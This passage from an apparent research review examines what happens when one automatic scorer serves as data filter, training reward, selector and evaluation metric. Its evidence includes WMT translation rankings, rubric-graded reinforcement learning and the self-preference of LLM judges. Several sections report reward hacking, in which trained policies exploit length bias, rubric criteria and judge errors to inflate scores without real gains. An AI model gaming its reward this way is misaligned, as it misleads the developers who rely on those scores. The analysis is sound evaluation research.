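| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English, reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
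| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

CometKiwi23-XXL's selections had more error points than greedy decoding in all seven rows. Most of the differences in the table are too small to be statistically significant on their own. In all five that are significant, selecting with a single metric made the translations worse.

The selected translations were often more fluent but less accurate. In Chinese–English reviews, selecting with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller writes that an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors, while XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000.

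Part of the reason may be that MBR decoding with MetricX compares translations only with each other and ignores the source text. It can therefore select a translation with a fluent mistake if that mistake appears in many of the samples.

Earlier studies had found that human raters preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR's benefit used to come mainly from better fluency and style, and that modern language models are already fluent. If so, the errors that selection introduces would outweigh the remaining benefit. They also considered whether the metrics had failed on unfamiliar kinds of text, but found no clear pattern across domains. The study used only one translation model and one rater per translation, so the balance could differ for other systems.

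### Selecting with several metrics at once

The ensemble ranks the 128 samples once with each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. Because it uses only ranks, the metrics' different scales don't matter. The version in the table combined learned and lexical metrics whose licences allow commercial use. Across the six language pairs, it produced significantly fewer error points than greedy decoding, and it was the best system in five of them.

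Averaging helps because different metrics make different mistakes. In the seller example, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave the wrong translation lower scores than the greedy one, so an ensemble that included them could avoid it. In the simple model, if two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.75, and best-of-16 then raises true quality by 1.34 instead of 1.25.

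However, a developer who uses all the good metrics for selection has none left for evaluation. Lexical metrics are less closely related to the learned ones, but they are poor substitutes. On the Chinese–English translations that the human raters assessed, chrF had a rank correlation of 0.04 with their judgements, compared with 0.28 for XCOMET-XXL. Kovacs and colleagues recommend human evaluation where possible and regard the automatic evaluation of such systems as an open problem.

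### An automatic winner in the 2025 translation competition

The machine translation conference WMT runs an annual competition in which human ratings decide the official ranking. In 2025, the ratings for English–Chinese alone took about 200 hours. With 60 systems to evaluate, the organisers first ranked them automatically and then sent about 18 per language pair to human raters.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRank, an automatic ranking that averages five scores for most language pairs, after putting them on a common scale. Three scores come from the learned metrics MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The other two come from GPT-4.1 and Command A, language models prompted to judge translations using the GEMBA-ESA method. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, which have little data, the organisers used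 only a version of chrF.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Tencent, came first on AutoRank in 30 of 31 language pairs. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company trained its translation models. The reinforcement learning reward combined

- a score from XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of one of AutoRank's metrics;
- a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt adapted from GEMBA;
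- a measure of how many important terms matched the reference translation;
- a penalty for repetition.

Tencent also filtered training data with CometKiwi and GEMBA, so metrics closely related to four of AutoRank's five scorers had shaped the models before the competition. Only MetricX had no closely related metric among the rewards and filters.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human results for 16 language pairs. AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of these, but the human ratings were consistent with first place in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with the best other system in seven pairs. Human scores run from 0 to 100. A range of ranks means the ratings couldn't separate the systems within it, and the ranks include a human translation as an entrant. Shy-hunyuan-MT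 had an AutoRank of 1.0, the best possible, in every row.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Its human rank | Best other system, human score | That system's AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 6.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 2.5 |
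| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 3.4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 | 4.4 |

The organisers suggest that Tencent's training rewards may explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to put the same system first in 30 language pairs, although the highest-ranked system on any noisy measure does tend to do worse on a second one. The organisers also saw other systems fall in the human ranking, and at least some of those systems had used metrics for training or reranking.

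Training on metrics may still have been a good way to build the system. Human raters scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than GPT-4.1 in six of the 15 language pairs where they assessed both. Among systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness, it was the best in ten pairs. The evidence counts against the metrics as a measure of this system, but we can conclude much less from it about their value as a training reward.

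### Optimised errors and common blind spots

The organisers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce AutoRank's bias towards systems that use metrics for reranking, but some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward. A scorer may lose its independence from one year to the next as developers start to train on it.

The separate scores for English–Czech suggest that GEMBA-ESA still helped a little. All three learned metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro; XCOMET-XL gave them 0.639 and 0.574. MetricX did so even though Tencent doesn't list it among its rewards, as you would expect if the learned metrics share errors. Both GEMBA-ESA judges put Gemini slightly ahead, as the human raters did. Tencent had used a similar prompt, but with a different language model.

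Optimisation isn't the only cause of inflated scores. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The organisers point out that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this, because they typically don't take the target language as an input. The system Wenyiil had an AutoRank of 2.5 and a human score of 1.4. A metric that misses this kind of error can overrate a system whether or not the developer trained on that metric. Optimising for the metric makes the overrating worse if it leads the system to make more of these errors.

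The human ratings also contain errors. For Egyptian Arabic, different annotators' scores correlated at 0.96, so the very low score is hard to dispute. For Japanese, they correlated at only 0.28, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank is less certain.

AutoRank also determined which systems received human ratings. For English–Czech, 23 systems received none, and their automatic rank became their official result. Human evaluation could therefore correct the rank of an overrated system, but not the rank of a system that was excluded because the metrics underrated it.

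### When many systems have optimised the same metric

Optimisation can also make a metric worse at comparing the systems that used it. In the simple model, a score has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality across a policy's ordinary responses to a prompt. If several systems each return their best of 16 by that score, the returned responses all score highly, so their scores vary much less, but their true quality still varies a good deal. The correlation across these responses falls to 0.48. If a second scorer is equally accurate but has unrelated errors, its correlation with true quality falls only to 0.63.

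This may help to explain a finding that Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), the University of Amsterdam's team in the 2026 competition, report in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They used human ratings from 2025 to test ways of choosing among translations. For each of about 200 source texts, they drew eight translations by different systems and compared each method's ranking with the human one.

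The best of six learned metrics had a Kendall's τ of 0.052 for English–Chinese and 0.086 for English–Russian, where 0 is chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash also compared every pair of translations in both orders, and counting each translation's wins gave values of 0.224 and 0.306. For English–Russian, Gemini chose the translation with the highest human score 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

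The judge's success shows that the human ratings contained information the learned metrics missed, but not that optimisation caused the metrics to fail. AutoRank had already removed many weaker systems, which makes the rest harder to tell apart. The texts were also whole paragraphs, while the organisers note that researchers have mostly tested the metrics on single sentences.

Wu and colleagues used the Gemini judge to choose their translations for the 2026 competition, so an evaluation with the same judge would favour their system. A related weakness affects their evidence that repeatedly asking a model to improve its translation produces better candidates than sampling independently. They selected those translations with CometKiwi-XL and measured the results with COMET and MetricX, and Kovacs and colleagues found that metrics related to the one used for selection overrate the selected translations.

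Cohere's 2026 entry used a language-model judge even more widely. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe a model built on Cohere's general-purpose Command A+. They accepted synthetic translations for training only if these scored above 70 on GEMBA-ESA. A judge also marked errors in the model's drafts, which another model corrected to create preference pairs, and a language-model judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The headline comparison of translation quality then uses GEMBA and XCOMET-XL:

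| System | GEMBA, 2026 test set | XCOMET-XL, 2024 test set |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

The new model is 7.1 points better than Command A+ and 15.4 points better than Google Translate on GEMBA, but slightly worse than both on XCOMET-XL. The model may have improved in ways that XCOMET-XL can't detect, or its GEMBA score may be too high because GEMBA helped to select the training data. The two metrics also scored different test sets, which could explain some of the disagreement. Only human ratings of the same translations could settle the question. WMT (2026) again specifies human evaluation for the competition, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a findings paper on "contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

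### Where the score is still informative

A training score is useful for monitoring training because it shows whether the algorithm is raising the score, which is its immediate task. A sudden jump or collapse is a reason to read the policy's responses. The score usually overstates the policy's quality, so a failure to improve is more informative than a gain.

In an example from Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, a model's GEMBA-ESA score on the 2025 test set rose from 71.3 to 76.2 and then 80.1 over the first three training stages, but was 80.0 after reinforcement learning with a judge's reward. They traced the lack of progress to a few languages with little data, in which the judge was weak. A short final stage of preference training raised the score to 81.8. The automatic score was enough to reveal that something had gone wrong, but it was weaker evidence for the size of the gains, and human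 evaluation early in the project had found problems with tone, formality and idioms.

Developers can also track a second scorer during training, as Meta did for Llama 2. A fall in the second score is a clearer warning than a growing gap between the two scores, because the gap can grow while quality improves. In the simple model with a correlation of 0.5, the gap grows from 0.62 at n = 16 to 1.15 at n = 1,000, although true quality rises throughout. But the second score can also keep rising while quality falls, if both scorers share the error that the policy has learned to exploit.

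A score is more reliable for comparing systems that haven't been optimised against it. Errors on individual responses can then partly cancel out, as they did when Frick and colleagues used reward models to rank 20 language models. The developer has to check that neither the scorer nor a closely related model was used for training, selection or data filtering in any of the systems compared. That can be difficult when other companies don't publish their methods. The scorer's blind spots also remain, so the comparison needs at least some human ratings on each kind of task.

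Comparing two systems by a score they both optimised is fair only if they optimised it to a similar extent. Suppose system A's policy is truly better than system B's by 0.7, but A uses best-of-4 while B uses best-of-16. Relative to B's policy before selection, A's true gain is 1.43 and its measured gain is 2.16, while B's are 1.25 and 2.50. A is the better system, but B has the higher score because it chose from more responses. The same can happen in training if one run is longer or has a weaker KL penalty. A developer who wants to know which policy is better could give both systems the same n, or score unselected responses from each.

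## What happens when one scorer serves at several stages of a pipeline?

A developer can use one reward model to filter the training data, supply the training reward, pick the final answer and evaluate the result. Each of the first three stages changes the text that reaches the next, so the scorer's errors can build up.

### One error through four stages

Suppose a policy's answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length. The scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words. For simplicity, assume each stage raises average length and quality without changing the spread of either.

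The developer fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring quarter of its answers, trains it with a KL penalty of β = 1, and then uses best-of-16 sampling.

| After | Average length | Gain in true quality | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 357 words | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 407 words | 2.14 | 2.67 |
| Best-of-16 | 486 words | 3.72 | 4.65 |

The fourth stage, evaluation, does not change the text. It measures a gain of 4.65, of which 0.93 is reward for 186 extra words.

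The developer would see nothing wrong in the scores. They rise by 1.25 for each point of true quality at every stage, so progress looks steady, and fresh test prompts would give the same result. A plot of average length would show the change, but the developer would have to suspect length already to make one. The filter has also removed many short, good answers from the training data, so the policy writes fewer of them and best-of-16 has fewer to choose from.

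Misjudging one particular answer does less damage than a length bias, because the policy can't learn much from a single error but can learn to adjust the length of its answers to every prompt.

### A second pass with the same scorer

Reuse also wastes effort when the errors have no pattern. In the simple model used earlier, the score is true quality plus an independent error, each with a variance of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.414. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.271 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the top quarter by score raises the mean score by 1.271 × 1.414, or 1.80. Mean quality rises by half as much, 0.90.

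The filter also uses up most of the variation that the scorer can detect. The variance of the score falls from 2 to about 0.48. Quality can be split into two independent parts:

quality = score/2 + (quality − error)/2

The score carries no information about the second part, so filtering by score leaves its variance at 0.5. Among the remaining responses, quality has a variance of 0.48/4 + 0.5 = 0.62, and about four-fifths of that comes from the second part.

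Now suppose the retrained policy's responses have exactly the same mix of quality and error as the kept set. The developer again keeps the top quarter, using either the same scorer or a second one whose errors are equally large but unrelated to the first's.

| | True quality | First scorer's score | Second scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Second pass, same scorer | 1.39 | 2.78 | 1.39 |
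| Second pass, second scorer | 1.52 | 2.04 | 2.52 |

The second pass adds 0.49 to true quality with the same scorer and 0.62 with the independent one. A third pass with the same scorer would add only 0.38. The independent scorer also discards some of the responses that the first one overrated, which cuts the first scorer's average error from 0.90 to 0.52. With the same scorer, that error grows to 1.39.

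Switching scorers gives a modest advantage that depends on the assumption about retraining. If the new policy's responses were as varied as the original ones, as in the length example, a second pass with the same scorer would add another 0.90. Real policies don't copy their training data exactly, so the loss from reuse could be smaller than the table suggests, or larger if the policy learns the scorer's systematic errors more easily than it learns quality.

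### Repeated filtering is a kind of reinforcement learning

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when the cycle of scoring and retraining continues for many rounds. In each round, the model generates K candidates, a curator picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, and the next model trains on the picks. If K is very large and training is perfect, the new probability of a response x is

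p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

If each round of filtering weights an output x by e^(r(x)), then t rounds weight it by e^(t·r(x)). The resulting policy is the one that reinforcement learning would reach with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1/t, so ten rounds of filtering are equivalent to training with β = 0.1.

The equivalence matters for a pipeline that does both. If a developer filters for ten rounds and then trains against the same reward with β = 0.1, the exponents add to 20, and the result is what β = 0.05 would have given from the original model. The KL penalty wouldn't count the first half of that shift away from the original model, because it measures distance from the filtered model.

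Ferbach and colleagues also prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least an amount proportional to its variance. If the reward has an upper limit, the variance shrinks to zero, and the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 that the curation step had picked. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost nothing but aeroplanes, as that reward favours. The second experiment is more worrying because it rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, which does not measure which class is better. The average reward rose, but the mix of classes became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than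 others.

Adding real images prevented most of this. With two parts real data to one part filtered data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the reward rose and then levelled off. Drift in such mixtures has a proven limit. For example, if each pick is made from four candidates and a sixth of the training data is synthetic, the KL divergence from the original data can't exceed 0.92 nats, no matter how many rounds there are.

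### Language models that score themselves

In self-rewarding training, one language model writes responses, judges them and then trains on those judgments, usually with DPO. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that the model improved at both answering and judging over three rounds. Its responses also grew longer, and the paper notes that longer responses tend to get higher quality estimates. GPT-4 judged the responses on some of the benchmarks, so part of the measured gain may come from length.

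Later methods correct for length explicitly. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model scores its own responses with the reward implied by its DPO training, and the paper describes a length correction as critical. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) labels every round with a single fixed reward model and adds a length penalty. Neither correction would help with an error the developers had not anticipated.

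If the judge doesn't improve along with the policy, its feedback becomes less useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this problem motivated Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the model on its own assessments of its judgments. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the case in which the current model determines the reward and the loop is "entirely self-contained". Such a loop can make better use of information already in the model, but it has no outside evidence to correct a mistaken preference.

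Outside evidence seems to help a lot. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to be both policy and judge. For open-ended prompts, the model ranked its own answers, and the ranking supplied the reward. The same training batches also contained problems with checkable answers and existing preference data, which rewarded the model for ranking responses correctly. The model scored 16.46 on AIME competition mathematics, against 12.08 for a policy trained with a separate reward model. It also became a slightly better judge than that reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench.

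This is the most favourable result for combining the roles, and the AIME gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the result doesn't support reusing the score as a metric, because Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the chat benchmark.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution. One model both solves tasks and writes the criteria for scoring them. Because the two roles could adapt to each other and inflate the scores, the method rewards the criteria only when they rank verified successes above verified failures.

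A loop can also retrain the scorer, with mixed benefits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a stronger reward model to represent true quality in simulations. Overoptimisation decreased as the scorer was retrained each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. A scorer's errors can spread when it trains on its own labels, so *GRAM-R²* (2025) keeps only the most confident ones. Keeping 500,000 labels per round worked better than keeping 300,000, which was too little data, or 700,000, which included too many wrong labels.

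### Rubric graders as reward and benchmark

Many developers now train on *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Since many benchmarks also use rubrics, developers can easily use one judge for both training and the final score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that a rise in the training rubric's own score is guaranteed and therefore is not evidence that the policy improved.

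In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such a score can be. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with its own prompts and physician-written rubrics.

Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the judges had widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The policy's responses had also become less varied and more like templates.

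Claude may be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The benchmark had new prompts and criteria, but using it with the same judge did not reveal the problem.

Changing the judge without changing the criteria may not be enough either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies to check criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

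Even so, the policy trained with the stronger judge got worse in most respects. The panel of three models preferred it to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without them. On 7-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

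The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the length example, except that the error was in the criteria, so every judge who applied them correctly would share it. Each setting had only one training run, and the rubric-free verdicts also came from language models.

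In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training reward, and its scores on 81 validation prompts were used both to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to report that checkpoint's result. The score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at the chosen checkpoint. An independent judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded fresh responses from the same two models, and its scores rose less, from 0.772 to 0.795. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with the first judge but only from 25 to 26 with the second. Reusing a judge would be expected to inflate its measured gain in this way, but with so few prompts and newly sampled responses, the difference could be chance.

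A separate evaluator reduces these risks, but how much depends on how independent it is of the training scorer. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) trains with Qwen3-8B as the judge and evaluates with Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-120B in training and o3 for the benchmark, though both only check whether an answer matches a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies could score highly with the evaluator used to train their training judge, and with a second OpenAI judge, without giving better answers.

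### Judges and their relatives

Evaluators from the same model family are a concern partly because judges tend to favour text from their own family. A judge ranking its own answers first isn't enough to show this bias, because those answers may be the best. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore measures the bias against a separate estimate of quality. Other researchers keep the answer fixed and change the judge.

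Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, with or without a rubric. The bias was about half as large when they ranked conversations with simulated patients. These comparisons can't prove that the other judges were right, but it is unlikely that every model is the best judge of its own answers.

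*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family. In its experiment with four families of open models, no judge saw its own answers, but a judge from the same family still gave a model 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did, with a range from 3.4 to 8.4. The corrected bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, whereas a naive comparison would have put it at 16 for Qwen and zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

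Judges in the same study also assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family. Accounting for this in a statistical model removed 61% of the bias, though that doesn't prove that the higher probability causes the bias. If it does, a judge used for both training and evaluation would push a policy towards text to which the judge assigns high probability, and then give that text a higher benchmark score.

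Precise criteria don't remove a judge's bias toward its own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs passed specific tests, which can be checked by running the code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. That ratio overstates the problem, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct and the failures in its own programs were harder to spot. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 relative to a panel's verdicts, and Gemma-4B gave itself 10.9, but the largest Gemma model marked itself down slightly. In a separate test on following instructions, majority votes by five judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

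### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on answers from the judge itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

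The leakage score measures how far the related judge's win rate for a student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives the student 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the average is 50%, and the 12-point excess gives that student a score of 24%. The full score averages this over the two students in a pair.

The GPT-4o and Gemini pair had a score of 23.6%. In follow-up experiments based on this pair, some of them with newly trained students, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

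| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't present in every pair. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1%. That could mean that neither judge was biased, or that both had similar preferences and favoured both students equally, a bias this score can't detect.

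The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students, so they probably did not favour them deliberately. A small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests that each had learned a recognisable style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Most of these figures concern a model that writes training data, whereas a reward model only scores it. In the closest experiment to a reward model's work, GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better of two responses, and the student trained on those choices with DPO. Leakage was only 5.2%. Choosing between two responses conveys much less of the judge's style than writing 30,000 complete answers. But the experiment used a single round with two candidates per prompt, and leakage might grow with stronger selection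 or repeated rounds.

### How much of the chain these studies cover

None of these experiments uses one scorer for all four jobs and replaces it one stage at a time. Of the six in the table, two test a single job, three test two jobs, and one tests three.

| Study | Jobs for the same or a related scorer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues | Data filter, over many rounds | Mix of image classes |
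| Lu and colleagues | Training reward, from the policy itself | Checked answers and GPT-4o |
| Yang and colleagues | Training reward, metric | Judge from another company |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Training reward, metric | Three-model panel, with and without rubrics |
| Li and colleagues, DPO experiment | Labelling pairs, metric | Judge from another family |
| *Autorubric* | Training reward, choice of checkpoint, metric | Judge from another company |

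Cohere came closer to full reuse with *Command A* and its 2026 translation model, but both reports describe how a product was built, so they can't show how much each reuse added to the reported gain.

A developer also cannot predict the effect of a longer pipeline by adding up the two-job results. In the worked example, the second pass gained less than the first because the first had already removed most of the variation that the scorer could detect, while a patterned error such as length bias kept growing at every stage. Some evidence also suggests that the best scorer differs from stage to stage. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite web pages as pretraining data, found that a simple text classifier, previously the best available tool for selecting pages, was a poor reward for the rewriting model. The score that worked as a reward was no better than the classifier at selecting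 pages.

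## Can one scorer be made fit for several jobs?

Much of the evidence so far counts against giving one scorer several jobs, but developers have good reasons to do it. Preference labels are expensive: Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, and few developers could afford to repeat that for every job. A single scorer also means only one model to host and one list of known flaws to check. Separate scorers can conflict, for instance if the filter selects long answers and the training reward penalises them. If both were trained on the same comparisons, they probably share many errors, so the second adds cost but not much protection.

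Reuse can even help, as when Balashankar and colleagues train a policy for the best-of-n selection that the same score will later make.

### A reward for training, reranking and locating errors

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for reuse. Its method, R-AIRL, learns a reward from worked solutions, without preference pairs or step labels. A classifier gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of belonging to good reasoning. Its good examples are the expert solutions and any policy solutions that reach the expert's answer. Its bad examples are policy solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately inserted mistakes. The reward is the log-odds of "good", averaged over the solution's tokens. Training alternates between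 the classifier and the policy, with three classifier updates for each policy update.

The team built a *sparse* version that scores only the last token, an *interval* version that scores every fifteenth token, and a *dense* version that scores every token. They tested each with three small language models on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions and a broad set of exam questions.

Using the best version of the reward for each model and dataset, training on the reward beat ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine cases. Best-of-16 selection with the reward beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. These are good results for a single method, but the versions were not equally good at every job. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where fine-tuning on the expert solutions reached 70.1%.

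| Version | Accuracy after training | Then with best-of-16 | Gain from best-of-2 on the fine-tuned model's answers | Right answer outscores wrong one | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85.8% | 88.8% | 6.0 points | 69.9% | 8.3% |
| Interval | 78.8% | 82.5% | 5.4 points | 70.1% | 7.5% |
| Dense | 38.4% | 55.7% | 6.4 points | 71.4% | 45.2% |

All three versions ranked answers about equally well, but training on the dense one left the policy far worse than ordinary fine-tuning did. The dense version produced the largest reranking gain in the study, 17.4 points, but only because training on it had left the policy so much room to improve. The last column gives the average gap between the probability of a right answer implied by the score and the actual share of right answers. A developer who picked the dense version for its ranking and then set a cut-off of "80% likely to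 be right" would get a very poor filter.

To test whether the reward could locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With the dense versions, the drop was within one token of the change 48–66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Their headline figure of 86.1% counts drops within seven tokens on either side, where chance would give 56%. The classifier had trained on the same kinds of inserted mistake, so it may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally. The sparse version, usually the best for training, can't locate errors because it gives only one score per solution.

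R-AIRL also relies on answer checking more than it first appears to. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% when the team stopped sorting examples by whether their answers agreed with the expert's. The team also chose checkpoints by accuracy on validation questions. Training directly on checked answers instead gave better results in all nine cases.

They did not test the reward as a data filter or an evaluation metric. Their training curves suggest it would be a poor metric, because the reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy.

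### One recipe with several judges

Aggarwal and colleagues present RLLM as a single way to train on problems whose answers are easy to check, problems whose answers are hard to check, and open-ended requests. For the mathematics experiments, they trained a judge from Qwen3-32B with a method from *J1* (2025). The policy, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled them right or wrong. The judge learned to reason about a solution and then give a verdict that matched the label. They then trained the policy with the judge's scores as the reward, without using reference answers.

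With the trained judge, the policy's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 43.4. It rose to 41.9 with the same Qwen3-32B as an untrained judge, and only to 36.1 with the best of three conventional reward models. On physics problems, which were not in the training data, the trained judge raised the score from 15.6 to 18.8.

The judge had to be trained on solutions from the right model. When the team trained it on solutions from a Llama model or from the larger Qwen3-8B, the policy reached only 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the result with the untrained judge. Both judges had become more accurate on held-out solutions from the model whose solutions they were trained on, so someone selecting judges by a standard accuracy test would have chosen them.

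RLLM supports reusing a training recipe more than reusing a single scorer. The team trained a second judge for problems with reference answers. For open-ended requests, they prompted Qwen3-1.7B, which they had not trained as a judge, to compare pairs of responses. They tested these judges only as training rewards, and evaluated the policies with other models wherever a simple rule couldn't check the answer.

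### Removing the prompt offset

Several repairs are meant to give a score a property it lacks. Some change how developers use the scorer's output without changing the scorer, as Clip and Delta do for step scores. The simplest of these remove the prompt offset by subtracting the score of a reference response or the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues' *calibrated score* goes further by replacing the score with a *quantile*, the share of the starting model's responses to that prompt that score lower.

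Suppose a developer samples five responses from the starting model for each of two prompts, then scores one new response to each.

| | Scores of the five samples | New response | Minus the average | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | −3.0, −2.8, −2.5, −2.4, −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |

Both repairs give the new responses the same score. If the 4-point difference between the prompts was only an offset, that is correct. But if the starting model answers prompt 1 well and gets prompt 2 wrong every time, the repairs hide that the second new response is also wrong, and a filter that keeps everything above 0.75 would accept it. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filters got worse when the average was subtracted, so the difference between prompts is often worth keeping.

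The three repairs differ in what else they change:

- A single reference response is cheap, but any error in its score shifts every response to that prompt. Best-of-n is unaffected, while a pooled filter gets a new random offset in place of the old one.
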